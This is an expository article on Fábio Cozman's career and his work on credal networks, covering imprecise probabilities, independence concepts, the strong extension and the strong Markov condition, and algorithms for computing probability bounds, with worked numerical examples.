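# Fábio Cozman's research on credal networks and imprecise probabilities

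## Sets of probabilities, Bayesian networks and Cozman's part in the field

A credal network is a graphical model of uncertainty. Like a Bayesian network, it combines probabilities with a graph whose arrows show which variables bear directly on which others. A Bayesian network requires a single number for each probability, while a credal network allows a set of values. Researchers in artificial intelligence began to study such models around 1990, and Fábio Gagliardi Cozman has contributed to their theory since the second half of the 1990s.

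Cozman is a Brazilian engineer and computer scientist. He took degrees in electrical engineering (1989) and mechanical engineering (1991) at the University of São Paulo and a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 1997, according to *Fabio Gagliardi Cozman*, a profile kept by FAPESP, the São Paulo state research funder. At Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, he worked on a lunar rover project and was supervised by Eric Krotkov. *Fabio Cozman's Home Page* lists him as Full Professor at the Escola Politécnica, the University of São Paulo's engineering school, and as director of both the university's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning and C4AI, an AI research centre backed by the university, FAPESP and IBM.

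### Why a set and not a number

US National Intelligence Estimate 29-51 concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 was "a serious possibility". When asked what odds they had in mind, its authors gave answers ranging from 20/80 to 80/20. *Thirty years of credal networks* (2020), a survey by Denis Mauá and his São Paulo colleague Cozman, expresses this range as 0.2 ≤ P(attack) ≤ 0.8.

Splitting the difference would give 0.5, but a reader who saw only that number could not distinguish the analysts' disagreement from the undisputed probability that a fair coin lands heads. One could also put a probability distribution over the possible values of P(attack), but this would require many more numbers from analysts who already disagree about one.

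Disagreement is only one source of imprecision. Cozman's 1997 conference paper, *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions*, also mentions two others. People may lack the time, patience or confidence to settle on exact values, or a modeller may want to simplify part of a model, say by deleting a link between two variables, and need to know how much this could change the answer.

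The formal object in all these cases is the credal set, a set K of probability distributions over the same variables. Authors usually take it to be closed and convex: it includes its own boundary, and any weighted average of two members is a member too. The lower probability of an event A is the smallest value that any member of K gives to A, and the upper probability is the largest:

lower P(A) = inf { P(A) : P in K }  and  upper P(A) = sup { P(A) : P in K }.

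The lower and upper probabilities can be computed from each other, since lower P(A) = 1 − upper P(not A). An extreme point, or vertex, of a credal set K is a member that is not a mixture of other members. If K has finitely many vertices, a list of them describes it completely, and the smallest and largest probabilities of any event always occur at vertices.

Suppose that a factory's records put the probability that a part is sound at 0.75 and the probability that it is faulty at 0.25, and that an engineer trusts the records only up to a point. A common way to express this is to "contaminate" the distribution. The engineer keeps a weight of 0.8 on (0.75, 0.25) and gives the other 0.2 to any distribution Q whatever, so that the credal set contains every distribution of the form

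0.8 × (0.75, 0.25) + 0.2 × Q.

With Q = (1, 0) this is (0.8, 0.2), and with Q = (0, 1) it is (0.6, 0.4). Every other Q gives a point on the line segment between them, so these two points are the vertices. The probability that the part is sound has a lower bound of 0.6 and an upper bound of 0.8.

Now an alarm goes off, and the engineer knows that it does so for 30% of sound parts and 90% of faulty ones. To update a credal set on evidence, one applies Bayes' rule separately to each member that gives the evidence a positive probability, and collects the results. Cozman avoids most of this work by using a result from the statisticians Girón and Ríos, which shows that it is enough to update the vertices and take the convex hull (the smallest convex set that contains the updated points). At (0.8, 0.2) the probability that the part is sound becomes 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or about 0.57. At (0.6, 0.4)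 it becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.36), or about 0.33. The records alone would have led to exactly 0.5. The width of the interval has grown slightly, from 0.20 to 0.24, so evidence does not always make an imprecise belief more precise.

For a variable with two values, a closed convex credal set is equivalent to a probability interval. With three values, different sets can give every event the same lower and upper probability. For example, let K be the convex hull of the six distributions obtained by reordering (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and let L be the convex hull of only (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). In both sets, the probability of each single value ranges from 0.2 to 0.5 and that of each pair from 0.5 to 0.8, but (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is in K and not in L. This is why Cozman, following Girón and Ríos, treats the set as basic and computes the bounds from it.

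### From Bayesian networks to credal networks

The estimate on Yugoslavia considered the attack together with related events. *30 Years of Credal Networks* (Mauá and Cozman, 2021) draws a simplified version as a graph. In it, the assassination of Tito or a coup could bring about a regime change, which could affect the Soviet decision to invade. That decision would influence a military build-up, propaganda and an attack, and the build-up and the attack both affect whether an invasion follows. The graph has eight yes-or-no variables, so a table with a probability for every combination of them would have 2⁸ = 256 entries.

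A Bayesian network replaces the big table with small ones. It is a directed acyclic graph, so no route along the arrows leads back to its start. Each variable has one conditional distribution for each combination of values of its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it). This replacement relies on the Markov condition, under which each variable is independent of its nondescendants once its parents are known. In the example, once we know whether the regime has changed, learning whether Tito was assassinated does not change the probability of a decision to invade.

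The product formula follows in two steps. List the variables so that parents always come before their children, and use the chain rule of probability to write the joint distribution as a product in which each variable depends on everything earlier in the list. Then use the Markov condition to strike out all the earlier variables except the parents:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | pa(X₁)) × … × P(Xₙ | pa(Xₙ)),

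where pa(Xᵢ) stands for the parents of Xᵢ. For the Yugoslavia graph, 18 numbers now suffice: one each for the assassination and the coup, four each for the regime change and the invasion, and two for each of the other four variables.

The Markov condition implies further independences, which we can find from the graph alone using a test called d-separation. A path between two variables may follow arrows in either direction. A collider is a variable where two arrows of the path meet head to head, and it blocks the path unless we have observed it or one of its descendants. Any other variable between the two ends blocks the path if we have observed it. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given what we have observed.

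The assassination and the coup show how a collider works. The only path between them runs through the regime change, where the arrows meet, so the two events are initially independent. Once we learn that the regime changed, they become relevant to each other, because evidence of a coup makes an assassination less necessary as an explanation. Build-up and propaganda, by contrast, are evidence about each other only until we know the decision to invade. The test is sound, but Cozman (2012) points out in the lecture slides *Credal Networks* that it is not complete, because particular probability values can make two variables independent even when the graph doesn't show it.

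In *Credal networks*, de Campos and Cozman (2008) taught students that a credal network is a Bayesian network in which convex constraints replace some or all of the exact probabilities. A constraint might be an interval, such as 0.1 ≤ P(a) ≤ 0.3, or a comparison, such as P(b | a) ≥ P(b | not a). If each constraint concerns a single conditional distribution, the network is "separately specified", and one can choose a distribution from each local credal set without regard to the others. The comparison above violates this condition because it relates two conditional distributions of the same variable.

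Cozman's 2012 slides adapt a 1991 example by Eugene Charniak. A family is out (F) or at home. When they are out, they tend to leave a light on (L) and put the dog in the yard (D). The dog may also be in the yard because of a bowel problem (B), and may be heard barking (H) when it is there. Cozman sets P(F) between 0.5 and 0.6, P(L | F) between 0.5 and 0.7, and P(L | not F) between 0.1 and 0.2, and asks for the probability that the family is out, given that the light is on. D, B and H are unobserved, so they drop out of the sum. By Bayes' rule, the probability is lowest when P(F) and P(L | F) are as small as possible and P(L | not F) is as large as possible, which gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.10), or about 0.71. The opposite choices give the highest value, 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.04), or about 0.91. Someone who sees the light can therefore be fairly confident that the family is out without choosing an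 exact prior.

This calculation treats the credal network as the set of all Bayesian networks formed by choosing one member from each local set. This is the most common interpretation, but there are others because independence can be defined in several ways when probabilities are sets. The small network has five free intervals, which give 2⁵ = 32 combinations of endpoints, and each additional interval doubles that number.

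### The field before Cozman

The basic ideas Cozman works with all came from others. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in the 1970s that a rational person's state of belief may be a convex set of probabilities, and the word "credal" comes from him. Girón and Ríos derived such sets from axioms about preference and called the result quasi-Bayesian theory. Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) is the field's most influential general treatment, and it convinced many readers that credal sets allow more than one reasonable concept of independence.

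In the 1960s, the artificial intelligence researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes objected that the information needed to assign numerical probabilities is not ordinarily available. For years, builders of expert systems preferred alternatives such as certainty factors, fuzzy logic and Dempster-Shafer theory. Bayesian networks led much of the field to accept probability in the 1980s, but they also revived the old complaint in a new form, since somebody had to supply all the numbers. Mauá and Cozman give this difficulty as one motive for allowing sets of values, and testing the robustness of a network's conclusions as another. They suspect that a third motive mattered more to AI researchers, namely that credal sets could express many of the rival formalisms, so one theory might cover them all.

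Mauá and Cozman find it hard to say when the first credal network appeared. Their best candidate for the earliest Bayesian network with set-valued parameters is in a 1990 paper by María Teresa Lamata and Serafín Moral. Bjørnar Tessem published a method for propagating probability intervals through a network in 1992, and José Cano, Miguel Delgado and Moral published an axiomatic framework for propagating uncertainty in directed acyclic networks in 1993. Mauá and Cozman regard the work of Cano and colleagues as perhaps the most representative of the period. By the time Cozman finished his doctorate, others had already developed the model and several algorithms for it.

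Cozman acknowledges these debts in his 1997 paper, where he considers two ways of combining the local credal sets into a joint one. The first takes the largest joint set compatible with the local sets. He credits Walley with this idea and its name, natural extension, and claims priority only for the algorithmic analysis in networks. The second multiplies out every combination of local vertices and takes the convex hull of the products. Here he cites earlier work by Andrés Cano, José Cano and Moral and builds new algorithms on a transformation of theirs. He still called the models quasi-Bayesian networks, but by 2000 he had published "Credal networks" in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Mauá and Cozman describe the article's contribution as one of representation, above all of how to express independence and irrelevance when probabilities are imprecise. In his 2005 survey, "Graphical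 models for imprecise probabilities", Cozman tried to gather everything then known about the subject.

### SIPTA and its symposia

People who work on these questions meet at the International Symposium on Imprecise Probabilities: Theories and Applications (ISIPTA), which began in Ghent in 1999 and takes place every two years. Cozman, Robert Nau and Teddy Seidenfeld were the main organisers of the 2005 meeting at Carnegie Mellon, according to the conference report *Dealing with Imprecise Probabilities*. The bibliography dblp also lists a paper that Cozman and Jaime Ide presented there on approximate inference in credal networks. His later symposium papers have moved towards logic. In *The Joy of Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, Cozman (2019) argued for a programming language of rules and uncertain facts in which each consistent program defines a credal set.

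Cozman was a founding member of the Society for Imprecise Probabilities: Theories and Applications (SIPTA), which dates from February 2002. According to SIPTA's published list of committees, he was newsletter editor from 2002 to 2006 and an at-large member from 2006 to 2009, on a committee that also included Levi. He was president from July 2013 to July 2015 and then, as outgoing president, an advisory member until July 2017.

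He has also taught regularly at the society's schools, week-long courses for students that SIPTA has run in even-numbered years since 2004. He lectured on credal networks with Cassio de Campos at Montpellier in 2008, alone at Pescara in 2012, and with Mauá at the online school of December 2020. The 2020 lectures, *Credal Networks* (Cozman and Mauá, 2020), covered much the same ground as their survey. At Bristol in August 2022 he advised the organisers and taught a day on imprecise probabilities in AI with de Campos and Alessandro Antonucci (SIPTA, 2022). That November he gave a SIPTA online seminar on uncertain arguments in AI.

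Since then he has held no office in the society. He is not on the committee that took over in July 2023, listed in the minutes of SIPTA (2023), or on the one announced by SIPTA (2025). He has continued his research. For the 2023 symposium, Mauá and Cozman (2023) wrote *Specifying Credal Sets With Probabilistic Answer Set Programming*, in which they worked out which credal sets probabilistic answer set programs can express once the probabilities in them may be imprecise.

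## What independence means when probabilities are sets

For a single distribution, the independence of X and Y is commonly defined in two ways. Either learning Y does not change the probabilities for X, so P(X | Y) = P(X), or the joint distribution factorises, so P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y). The two definitions agree as long as no probability is zero. Luis de Campos and Serafín Moral (1995), in *Independence Concepts for Convex Sets of Probabilities*, found that the definitions are no longer equivalent when convex sets replace single distributions. (Luis de Campos is not Cassio de Campos, Cozman's frequent collaborator.) The Markov condition for credal networks relies on independence, so the same graph can describe different joint credal sets depending on the definition used.

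### Complete, strong and epistemic independence

In *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures*, Cozman (2000) uses an example from Walley's book with two yes-or-no variables, X and Y. Their probabilities of "yes", p(x) and p(y), both lie between 2/5 and 1/2.

X and Y are completely independent if every distribution in their joint credal set factorises. This is the obvious definition for someone who thinks X and Y are independent under a single true distribution whose probabilities we don't know. The drawback is that the resulting set is usually not convex. For example, suppose two distributions factorise, one with p(x) = p(y) = 2/5 and the other with p(x) = p(y) = 1/2. Their equal mixture has p(x) = p(y) = 0.45 and p(x, y) = 0.205, so it doesn't factorise, because p(x)p(y) = 0.2025.

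Strong independence requires factorisation only at the extreme points, so the set may also contain mixtures of those points that do not factorise. A closed convex set satisfies strong independence when it is the convex hull of a set that satisfies complete independence. Moral and Cano (2002) found in *Strong Conditional Independence for Credal Sets* that strong independence has several versions when it is conditional on a third variable.

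Walley's approach compares whole sets rather than their individual members. Y is epistemically irrelevant to X if the convex credal set for X stays the same whatever we learn about Y. If X is also epistemically irrelevant to Y, the two are epistemically independent. Cozman finds this easier to motivate than strong independence, because people use lower and upper expectations to make decisions, and irrelevance means that learning about Y doesn't change those expectations for X.

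The Russian statistician V. P. Kuznetsov proposed another concept of independence, under which the interval of expected values of a product f(X)g(Y) must equal the product of the intervals for f(X) and g(Y). In 2000 Cozman did not know whether this was equivalent to some form of strong independence. Cozman and de Campos (2014) studied its properties and algorithms for it in *Kuznetsov independence for interval-valued expectations and sets of probability distributions*, but Mauá and Cozman wrote in 2020 that little was still known about it.

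In the two-variable example, the largest joint set has four extreme points under strong independence and six under epistemic independence. Each row below lists p(x, y), p(x, not y), p(not x, y) and p(not x, not y), followed by the conditional probabilities they imply.

| Extreme point | p(x given y) | p(x given not y) | p(y given x) | p(y given not x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
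| 4/25, 6/25, 6/25, 9/25 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 1/5, 1/5, 3/10, 3/10 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/5, 3/10, 1/5, 3/10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 2/9, 2/9, 2/9, 3/9 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| 2/11, 3/11, 3/11, 3/11 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

The last two rows do not factorise. In the row of ninths, x and y make each other more probable, and in the row of elevenths, less probable. Still, every conditional probability in the table lies between 2/5 and 1/2, and each one covers exactly that interval over the whole set. So learning the value of either variable does not change the interval for the other.

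### The strong extension

The strong extension of a credal network is the largest joint credal set that fits the local sets and makes each variable strongly independent of its nondescendants given its parents. For a separately specified network with closed convex local sets, Mauá and Cozman build it in two steps. They first form the complete extension

C = { P : P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | π₁) × … × P(xₙ | πₙ), with each P(Xᵢ | πᵢ) in K(Xᵢ | πᵢ) },

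where πᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ and K(Xᵢ | πᵢ) is the local credal set for those values. The strong extension is the convex hull of C.

Every member of C is an ordinary Bayesian network. The convex hull adds only mixtures of these, and a mixture is never an extreme point, so every extreme point is a Bayesian network. Its local distributions must also be local vertices. If a local distribution were, say, 30% of one vertex and 70% of another, the whole product would be the same 30/70 mixture of two other products. Mauá and Cozman prove the converse, that every combination of local vertices gives an extreme point of the strong extension.

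Most earlier authors started from this formula, but Cozman derived it from strong independence in *Separation Properties*. He argued that a larger set would need an extreme point at which some variable still depended on its nondescendants given its parents, which strong independence forbids.

d-separation also survives, because it holds in each of the Bayesian networks at the extreme points. Cozman (1998), in *Irrelevance and Independence Relations in Quasi-Bayesian Networks*, had already proved something stronger, that d-separated variables are epistemically independent in the strong extension. His proof uses the fact that the lower expectation of any function of X occurs at an extreme point. There, evidence that d-separation rules out makes no difference, so it cannot change the lower expectation, and the lower expectations together determine the convex set.

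### One graph, several joint sets

In "Credal networks" (2000), Cozman based the theory on the fact that one network can have several extensions, which are joint credal sets that satisfy all its constraints. The modeller has to say which judgements of irrelevance or independence the graph represents. The article studies strong extensions, as well as natural extensions that also respect the judgements the modeller has stated.

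The 1998 paper shows how this choice affects an answer. It uses the network of the family and the dog, with different numbers. The probability that the family is out and the probability that the dog has a bowel problem each lie between 0.4 and 0.5, and every other probability is exact. Cozman asks how probable it is that the dog is in the yard, given that the light is on.

Without any irrelevance judgements, the bounds are 0 and 1, so the network is useless for this question. If we declare each variable's nondescendants irrelevant to it given its parents, the bounds become 0.382 and 0.451. Full epistemic independence gives the same bounds, and the strong extension narrows them to 0.386 and 0.446. The two uncertain causes have the same intervals as X and Y above, and the wider bounds come from the two extreme points that do not factorise. So some judgement of irrelevance was necessary here,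 but the choice between the concepts moved each bound by at most half a percentage point. This is only one five-variable network, so the gap may be larger in others.

Irrelevance is easy to write down in such a model. One copies each local constraint for every value of the nondescendants, so 0.4 ≤ p(f) ≤ 0.5 also has to hold given a bowel problem and given no bowel problem. Independence is harder to write down because the reverse requirement constrains the credal set for the nondescendants, which the network does not specify directly. Cozman ended the 1998 paper by asking, without answering, whether irrelevance should be the more fundamental notion.

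### Where epistemic independence breaks the graph

By 2000 Cozman was unhappy with both strong and epistemic independence. Strong independence behaved well, but every justification he knew of already assumed stochastic independence, which is awkward for a theory meant to be more basic than ordinary probability. Epistemic independence was better motivated, and *Separation Properties* tests whether it also lets independence relations be read from the graph.

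The test case is a chain of four yes-or-no variables, W → X → Y → Z, with seven intervals:

- p(w) is between 0.2 and 0.3;
- p(x | w) is between 0.1 and 0.2, and p(x | not w) between 0.8 and 0.9;
- p(y | x) is between 0.4 and 0.5, and p(y | not x) between 0.5 and 0.6;
- p(z | y) is between 0.7 and 0.8, and p(z | not y) between 0.1 and 0.2.

The strong extension has 2⁷ = 128 extreme points because each of the seven intervals has two ends. Cozman imagines a group of experts who keep only the 64 points where p(z | y) and p(z | not y) are respectively 0.7 and 0.2, or 0.8 and 0.1. The experts then add one more distribution, p*. The enlarged set satisfies every interval constraint and the Markov condition with epistemic independence.

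On the graph, X d-separates W from Z. But in the experts' set the lower probability of z is 8501/22707 (about 0.374) given x and 0.38 given both x and w, so w still provides information about z when x is known. The difference comes from p*, in which the link between Y and Z depends on W. Given x and not w, its values for p(z | y) and p(z | not y) are about 0.71 and 0.14. Each is within its interval, but in the 64 original distributions a low value of one always comes with a high value of the other.

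The usual proof that d-separation works relies on a property called contraction. Under contraction, if Y is irrelevant to X, and also irrelevant to W once we know X, then Y is irrelevant to X and W together. Cozman had examined such properties in a 1999 paper on irrelevance axioms. Epistemic independence does not satisfy contraction in the form the proof needs. Imposing contraction as an extra condition would restore d-separation, but Cozman thought this convoluted and a bit excessive.

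The experts assembled their set by hand, so it does not settle whether d-separation implies epistemic independence in the independent natural extension, the largest set that satisfies the same constraints. Cozman called this an important open question. Even for this small chain, the extension has more than six million extreme points.

### Revising a belief about one variable

His other objection does concern the largest set and uses the six extreme points in the table. Suppose an expert now tells us that p(y) is exactly 2/5. X and Y are independent, so it seems safe to keep p(X | Y) fixed and change only p(Y). Cozman does this to each of the six points.

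The four points that factorise collapse into two, (4/25, 6/25, 6/25, 9/25) and (1/5, 3/10, 1/5, 3/10), and in both p(y | x) is 2/5. The other two points give

(2/9, 2/9, 2/9, 3/9) → (1/5, 6/25, 1/5, 9/25), with p(y | x) = (1/5) / (1/5 + 6/25) = 5/11;

(2/11, 3/11, 3/11, 3/11) → (4/25, 3/10, 6/25, 3/10), with p(y | x) = (4/25) / (4/25 + 3/10) = 8/23.

Before we learn x, the probability of y is exactly 2/5. Afterwards it can be anything from 8/23 to 5/11, roughly 0.35 to 0.45, so X has become relevant to Y and the two are no longer epistemically independent. (Cozman's paper gives this range as 2/5 to 4/7, which does not match his own four points, but the conclusion is the same.) Y remains irrelevant to X, because the probability of x still ranges from 2/5 to 1/2 whether we learn y or not y.

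Cozman calls the missing property "belief separation". He objects that without it, a modeller can't revise one part of the network and leave the rest in place. The problem would disappear if we instead added p(y) = 2/5 as a new constraint and recomputed the independent natural extension, because epistemic independence would then force p(y | x) and p(y | not x) to equal 2/5. Cozman mentions this recomputation only as something that independence ought to make unnecessary.

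### The strong Markov condition

Cozman's remedy is to keep epistemic independence and strengthen the Markov condition. He argues that once we know a situation's direct causes, neither the past nor *changes in our beliefs* about the past should affect what we believe about the situation.

Cozman defines a "belief change with respect to Y" on a joint credal set. He writes one of the set's extreme points as p(X | Y) p(Y), replaces it in the list of extreme points with p(X | Y) p′(Y), where p′(Y) is any other distribution, and takes the convex hull of the new list. The strong Markov condition requires every variable to be epistemically independent of its nondescendants given its parents, regardless of any sequence of belief changes with respect to its nondescendants.

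The main theorem is that, in a credal network with convex local sets, the strong Markov condition holds if and only if every variable is strongly independent of its nondescendants given its parents. The largest set that satisfies this condition is therefore the strong extension, which has 128 extreme points rather than six million.

One direction of the proof is short. If the distribution of a variable given its parents ignores the nondescendants at every extreme point, no change of beliefs about the nondescendants can make them relevant. For the other direction, suppose that at some extreme point the probability of a value v still varies with the nondescendants D after we fix the parents at a. Use belief changes to replace all our beliefs about the past with one positive distribution p′. Bayes' rule then gives

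p(d | v, a) = p′(d | a) × p(v | a, d) / p(v | a).

The last fraction differs from 1 for some d, so learning v changes a probability that had been exact, and the variable is therefore relevant to its own past. The two-variable example uses the same argument, with p(y) = 2/5 as the exact probability.

The condition is stated without stochastic independence, so Cozman does avoid the circularity that bothered him. But a belief change operates on a single extreme point and preserves that point's p(X | Y). If a person's beliefs are the whole credal set, no single member's conditional distribution has to be preserved when those beliefs change. Once we allow belief changes of Cozman's kind, we can shrink the beliefs about the past to a single distribution. Irrelevance to the past then leaves no room for variation, and factorisation follows almost at once. The result therefore depends mostly on how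 belief change is defined. Cozman acknowledged that the condition still relies on individual probabilities, and he wrote that future work should define belief changes in terms of credal sets.

### The case for epistemic irrelevance

Others took the opposite approach and gave up symmetry. De Bock (2017), in *Credal Networks under Epistemic Irrelevance*, develops a theory of networks that he traces to Cozman's first work on the subject. The joint set, or "irrelevant natural extension", contains every distribution in which each variable's probabilities, given its parents and all its other nondescendants, stay inside the local set for those parents. The probabilities may change within that set as the other nondescendants vary.

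De Bock illustrates this with two unconnected variables, which can be pictured as coins that each have a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. His set includes a distribution in which the first coin lands heads with probability 1/4 if the second shows heads and 3/4 if it shows tails, so the coins can be strongly dependent even though they are nominally independent. He argues that people often assume exact independence for mathematical convenience, and that a model allowing bounded departures from it can then be more realistic.

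Epistemic irrelevance is not symmetric in general, and De Bock thinks it shouldn't be. In a chain from smoking to lung cancer to a medical test, the graph makes smoking irrelevant to the test result once we know whether the person has cancer, but it does not make the test result irrelevant to smoking. Reversing the arrows therefore changes what the chain means. In a Bayesian network the two chains are equivalent, although the people who build such networks feel that the direction matters.

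De Bock also replaces d-separation with AD-separation (the A stands for "asymmetric"), in which a known variable in the middle of a path blocks it only if the path leaves that variable along the direction of an arrow. He proved that AD-separation implies epistemic irrelevance in the irrelevant natural extension. In Cozman's chain, knowing X blocks the path from W to Z but not the path from Z to W. So W is irrelevant to Z given X, and the failure that p* caused cannot occur in this set. The theorem does not answer Cozman's question about the independent natural extension, where irrelevance must hold in both directions.

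De Bock objects to treating contraction as an axiom at all, because it presupposes that our beliefs about two variables together follow from our beliefs about one of them and our conditional beliefs about the other. This is true of a single distribution with no zero probabilities, but in general false of sets of distributions. His proofs avoid contraction and use sets of desirable gambles, which describe a person's beliefs by the bets they would accept. De Cooman and Miranda (2012), in *Irrelevant and Independent Natural Extension for Sets of Desirable Gambles*, had worked out how to combine separate beliefs in that framework.

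Zero probabilities are also a problem, because Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. De Bock avoids this by taking conditional probabilities as primitive. Cozman's *Independence for Sets of Full Conditional Probabilities, Sets of Lexicographic Probabilities* examines what the independence concepts become under this approach.

Which side is right seems to depend on what the set represents. If it represents ignorance about one true Bayesian network, the 128 extreme points are correct and p* should not have been included. If the set is itself the belief, De Bock's reading is more faithful, and Cozman's theorem gives someone who holds that belief little reason to switch. Later articles that cite Cozman's "Credal networks", including *Modelling epistemic irrelevance with choice functions* and *Markov conditions and factorization in logical credal networks*, extend the subject to other formalisms.

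### Does convexity earn its place?

Someone who believes in one true Bayesian network has no obvious use for the mixtures that the strong extension adds. De Bock prefers the complete extension for this reason and writes that he fails to understand why most authors choose the strong one.

The behavioural argument for convexity is that a set and its convex hull give the same lower and upper expectations, so, on Cozman's account in 2000, a person who holds one and a person who holds the other should count as having equivalent beliefs. Complete independence, however, treats the set and its hull differently. Cozman also saw that convexity weakens the case for factorisation, since a convex set whose extreme points all factorise can contain distributions that don't. His definition of strong independence therefore neither requires nor prohibits convexity. He returned to the conflict in a 2012 article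 in *Synthese*, "Sets of probability distributions, independence, and convexity", which the 2020 survey cites for the point that complete independence generally rules out a convex set.

In that survey, Mauá and Cozman say it is fair to ask whether the conceptual benefits of convexity are worthwhile. Most of the algorithms and complexity results they review would carry over essentially unchanged to complete independence, because the bounds on a probability occur at extreme points, which the complete extension already contains. They expect differences in some calculations about decisions, entropy and mutual information (a measure of how much one variable tells us about another). In the complete extension of that two-variable network, the mutual information of X and Y is always zero. In the strong extension, its upper bound is positive because of mixtures such as the one with p(x, y) = 0.205,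 even though the two sets agree on the bounds for every event.

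## Computing probability bounds in a credal network

The usual question for a credal network is how low and how high the probability of one value can go once we have observed others. For a query a and evidence e, the task under the strong extension is to find the minimum and maximum of

P(a | e) = P(a, e) / P(e),

ignoring any distribution that gives e probability zero. Mauá and Cozman prove that some combination of local extreme points attains each bound. If a distribution is a mixture of two others, its value of P(a | e) is a weighted average of theirs, so it can't be lower or higher than both.

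Their survey contains a network small enough to solve by hand. Y points to Z, P(Y=1) is exactly 0.8, P(Z=1 | Y=0) lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and P(Z=1 | Y=1) between 0.7 and 0.9. (A third variable has no link to these two, so we can drop it.) Then

P(Z=1) = 0.8 × P(Z=1 | Y=1) + 0.2 × P(Z=1 | Y=0),

which ranges from 0.56 + 0.08 = 0.64 to 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84. If we observe Z=1 and ask about Y, Bayes' rule gives a lower bound of 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12) = 14/17, or about 0.82, and an upper bound of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. The two lower bounds come from different vertices: the first needs P(Z=1 | Y=0) = 0.4 and the second needs 0.6. No single Bayesian network is the worst case for every question, so each query requires its own search.

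Here there are only four combinations to try. Da Rocha, Cozman and de Campos (2012) show how quickly the number grows in *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities*, a 2003 conference paper that went online later. In the network X → Y ← Z, suppose each variable has four values and each local credal set has four vertices. X and Z have one local set each, and Y has sixteen, one for each pair of parent values. That makes 4¹⁸ combinations, about 69 billion. Trying them all would take 19 hours at a million Bayesian networks a second.

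### Cozman's methods of 1997

Cozman's 1997 paper offered an exact method for the natural extension and several methods for the strong extension.

For the natural extension, the unknowns are the entries of the joint probability table. A constraint such as P(Z=1 | Y=1) ≥ 0.7 bounds a ratio, but multiplying both sides by P(Y=1) gives the linear constraint P(Z=1, Y=1) − 0.7 × P(Y=1) ≥ 0. The quantity to minimise, P(a, e) / P(e), is a ratio of two linear functions, so the task is a linear fractional program. Rescaling the unknowns so that the denominator equals 1 turns it into an ordinary linear program, which standard software solves exactly.

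The program is hard to solve because of its size. With s imprecise variables of m values each, it has mˢ unknowns, so ten variables with four values each need about a million. Cozman suggested solving the dual program, which has few unknowns and many constraints, and discarding redundant constraints. The bounds can also be uninformative, like those of 0 and 1 for the dog network, because this extension includes no irrelevance judgements.

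For the strong extension, Cozman started from the transformation by Cano, Cano and Moral, which gives each imprecise variable an extra parent, a "transparent variable", with one value for each vertex of the credal set. In the example above, Z would get a parent Z′ with four values, one for each pair of endpoints. Setting Z′ to a value selects a vertex, and the whole model becomes an ordinary Bayesian network. One can then run an inference for every setting of the transparent variables, or run a single large inference that keeps them all in the result and read off the extremes. The second option is faster but uses more memory, and neither reduces the number of combinations.

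Cozman's own step was to treat the transparent variables as random and give their values adjustable weights θ. Finding an upper bound then resembles fitting a Bayesian network's parameters to data. The slope of log P(a | e) with respect to the weight of vertex j is

[P(j | a, e) − P(j | e)] / θⱼ,

and standard Bayesian network algorithms supply both probabilities. To see it work, fix P(Z=1 | Y=0) at 0.5 in the small network and put equal weights on 0.7 and 0.9 as values of P(Z=1 | Y=1). For the query Y=1 given Z=1, the vertex 0.9 has probability 0.5625 given both the answer and the evidence, and about 0.554 given the evidence alone. The slope is positive, so the search shifts weight towards 0.9, the right vertex for the upper bound.

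A second search, QEM, adapts the expectation-maximization algorithm. In each round it computes an expected log-likelihood under the current weights, then changes the weights to increase it. Cozman states that QEM converges, but only to a local maximum, which may be below the true upper probability. An interval found this way can be too narrow, which can make a conclusion look more robust than it is.

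Lavine's bracketing algorithm, which Cozman brought to credal networks, avoids this. The lower bound on P(a | e) exceeds a number k exactly when the minimum of P(a, e) − k × P(e) is positive, and this expression has no ratio. For Y=1 given Z=1 and k = 0.8, the minimum is 0.016, so the lower bound is above 0.8. For k = 0.85 it is −0.018, so the bound is below 0.85. Repeatedly halving the interval between these values converges on the lower bound, 14/17. Each step solves a signomial program (an optimisation over polynomial terms with positive or negative coefficients), and methods exist that find the global optimum.

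Cozman left the practical tests for later. In 2003, da Rocha and colleagues still listed gradient search and geometric programming among ideas nobody had implemented for credal networks.

### Discarding vertices early

Variable elimination computes a probability in a Bayesian network by summing out one variable at a time, leaving a smaller table after each step. In a credal network, each table becomes a set of tables, one for each choice of vertices so far. Tables that are mixtures of others can be deleted because they are not needed for a bound. However, da Rocha and Cozman (2013) report in *Inference with Separately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks*, a 2002 conference paper later posted online, that this rarely helps in about six dimensions or more, where few points are mixtures of the others.

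Because the local sets are separately specified, their remedy, separable variable elimination, can split each set of tables by the values of the conditioning variables and prune each part separately. In a polytree, each pruning step then needs at most as many dimensions as a single variable has values. They also found that when an observed variable has no children, only the lowest and highest probabilities of the observed value matter. With three values per variable and five vertices per set, this shortcut reduces the 48.8 million combinations for X → Y ← Z to 12,800.

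On an 18-variable polytree that models why a car won't start, the algorithm examined 3,490 vertices out of more than a billion candidates. On a smaller network with loops, it examined 2,393 out of about a million. Enumeration could not handle either network. These two examples are illustrations rather than a benchmark, and the method still could not solve the 4¹⁸ example.

The 2003 paper computed both outer and inner bounds on the answer to that example. For outer bounds, which enclose the true interval, it improved Tessem's interval method for polytrees. The new version, A/R+, applies separable variable elimination at each node before reducing the result to intervals again. For inner bounds, a local search fixes every local set at one vertex, changes one set at a time to its best vertex, and repeats until nothing improves. A branch-and-bound search then fixes vertices one by one and abandons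 any branch whose outer bound cannot improve on the best value found so far.

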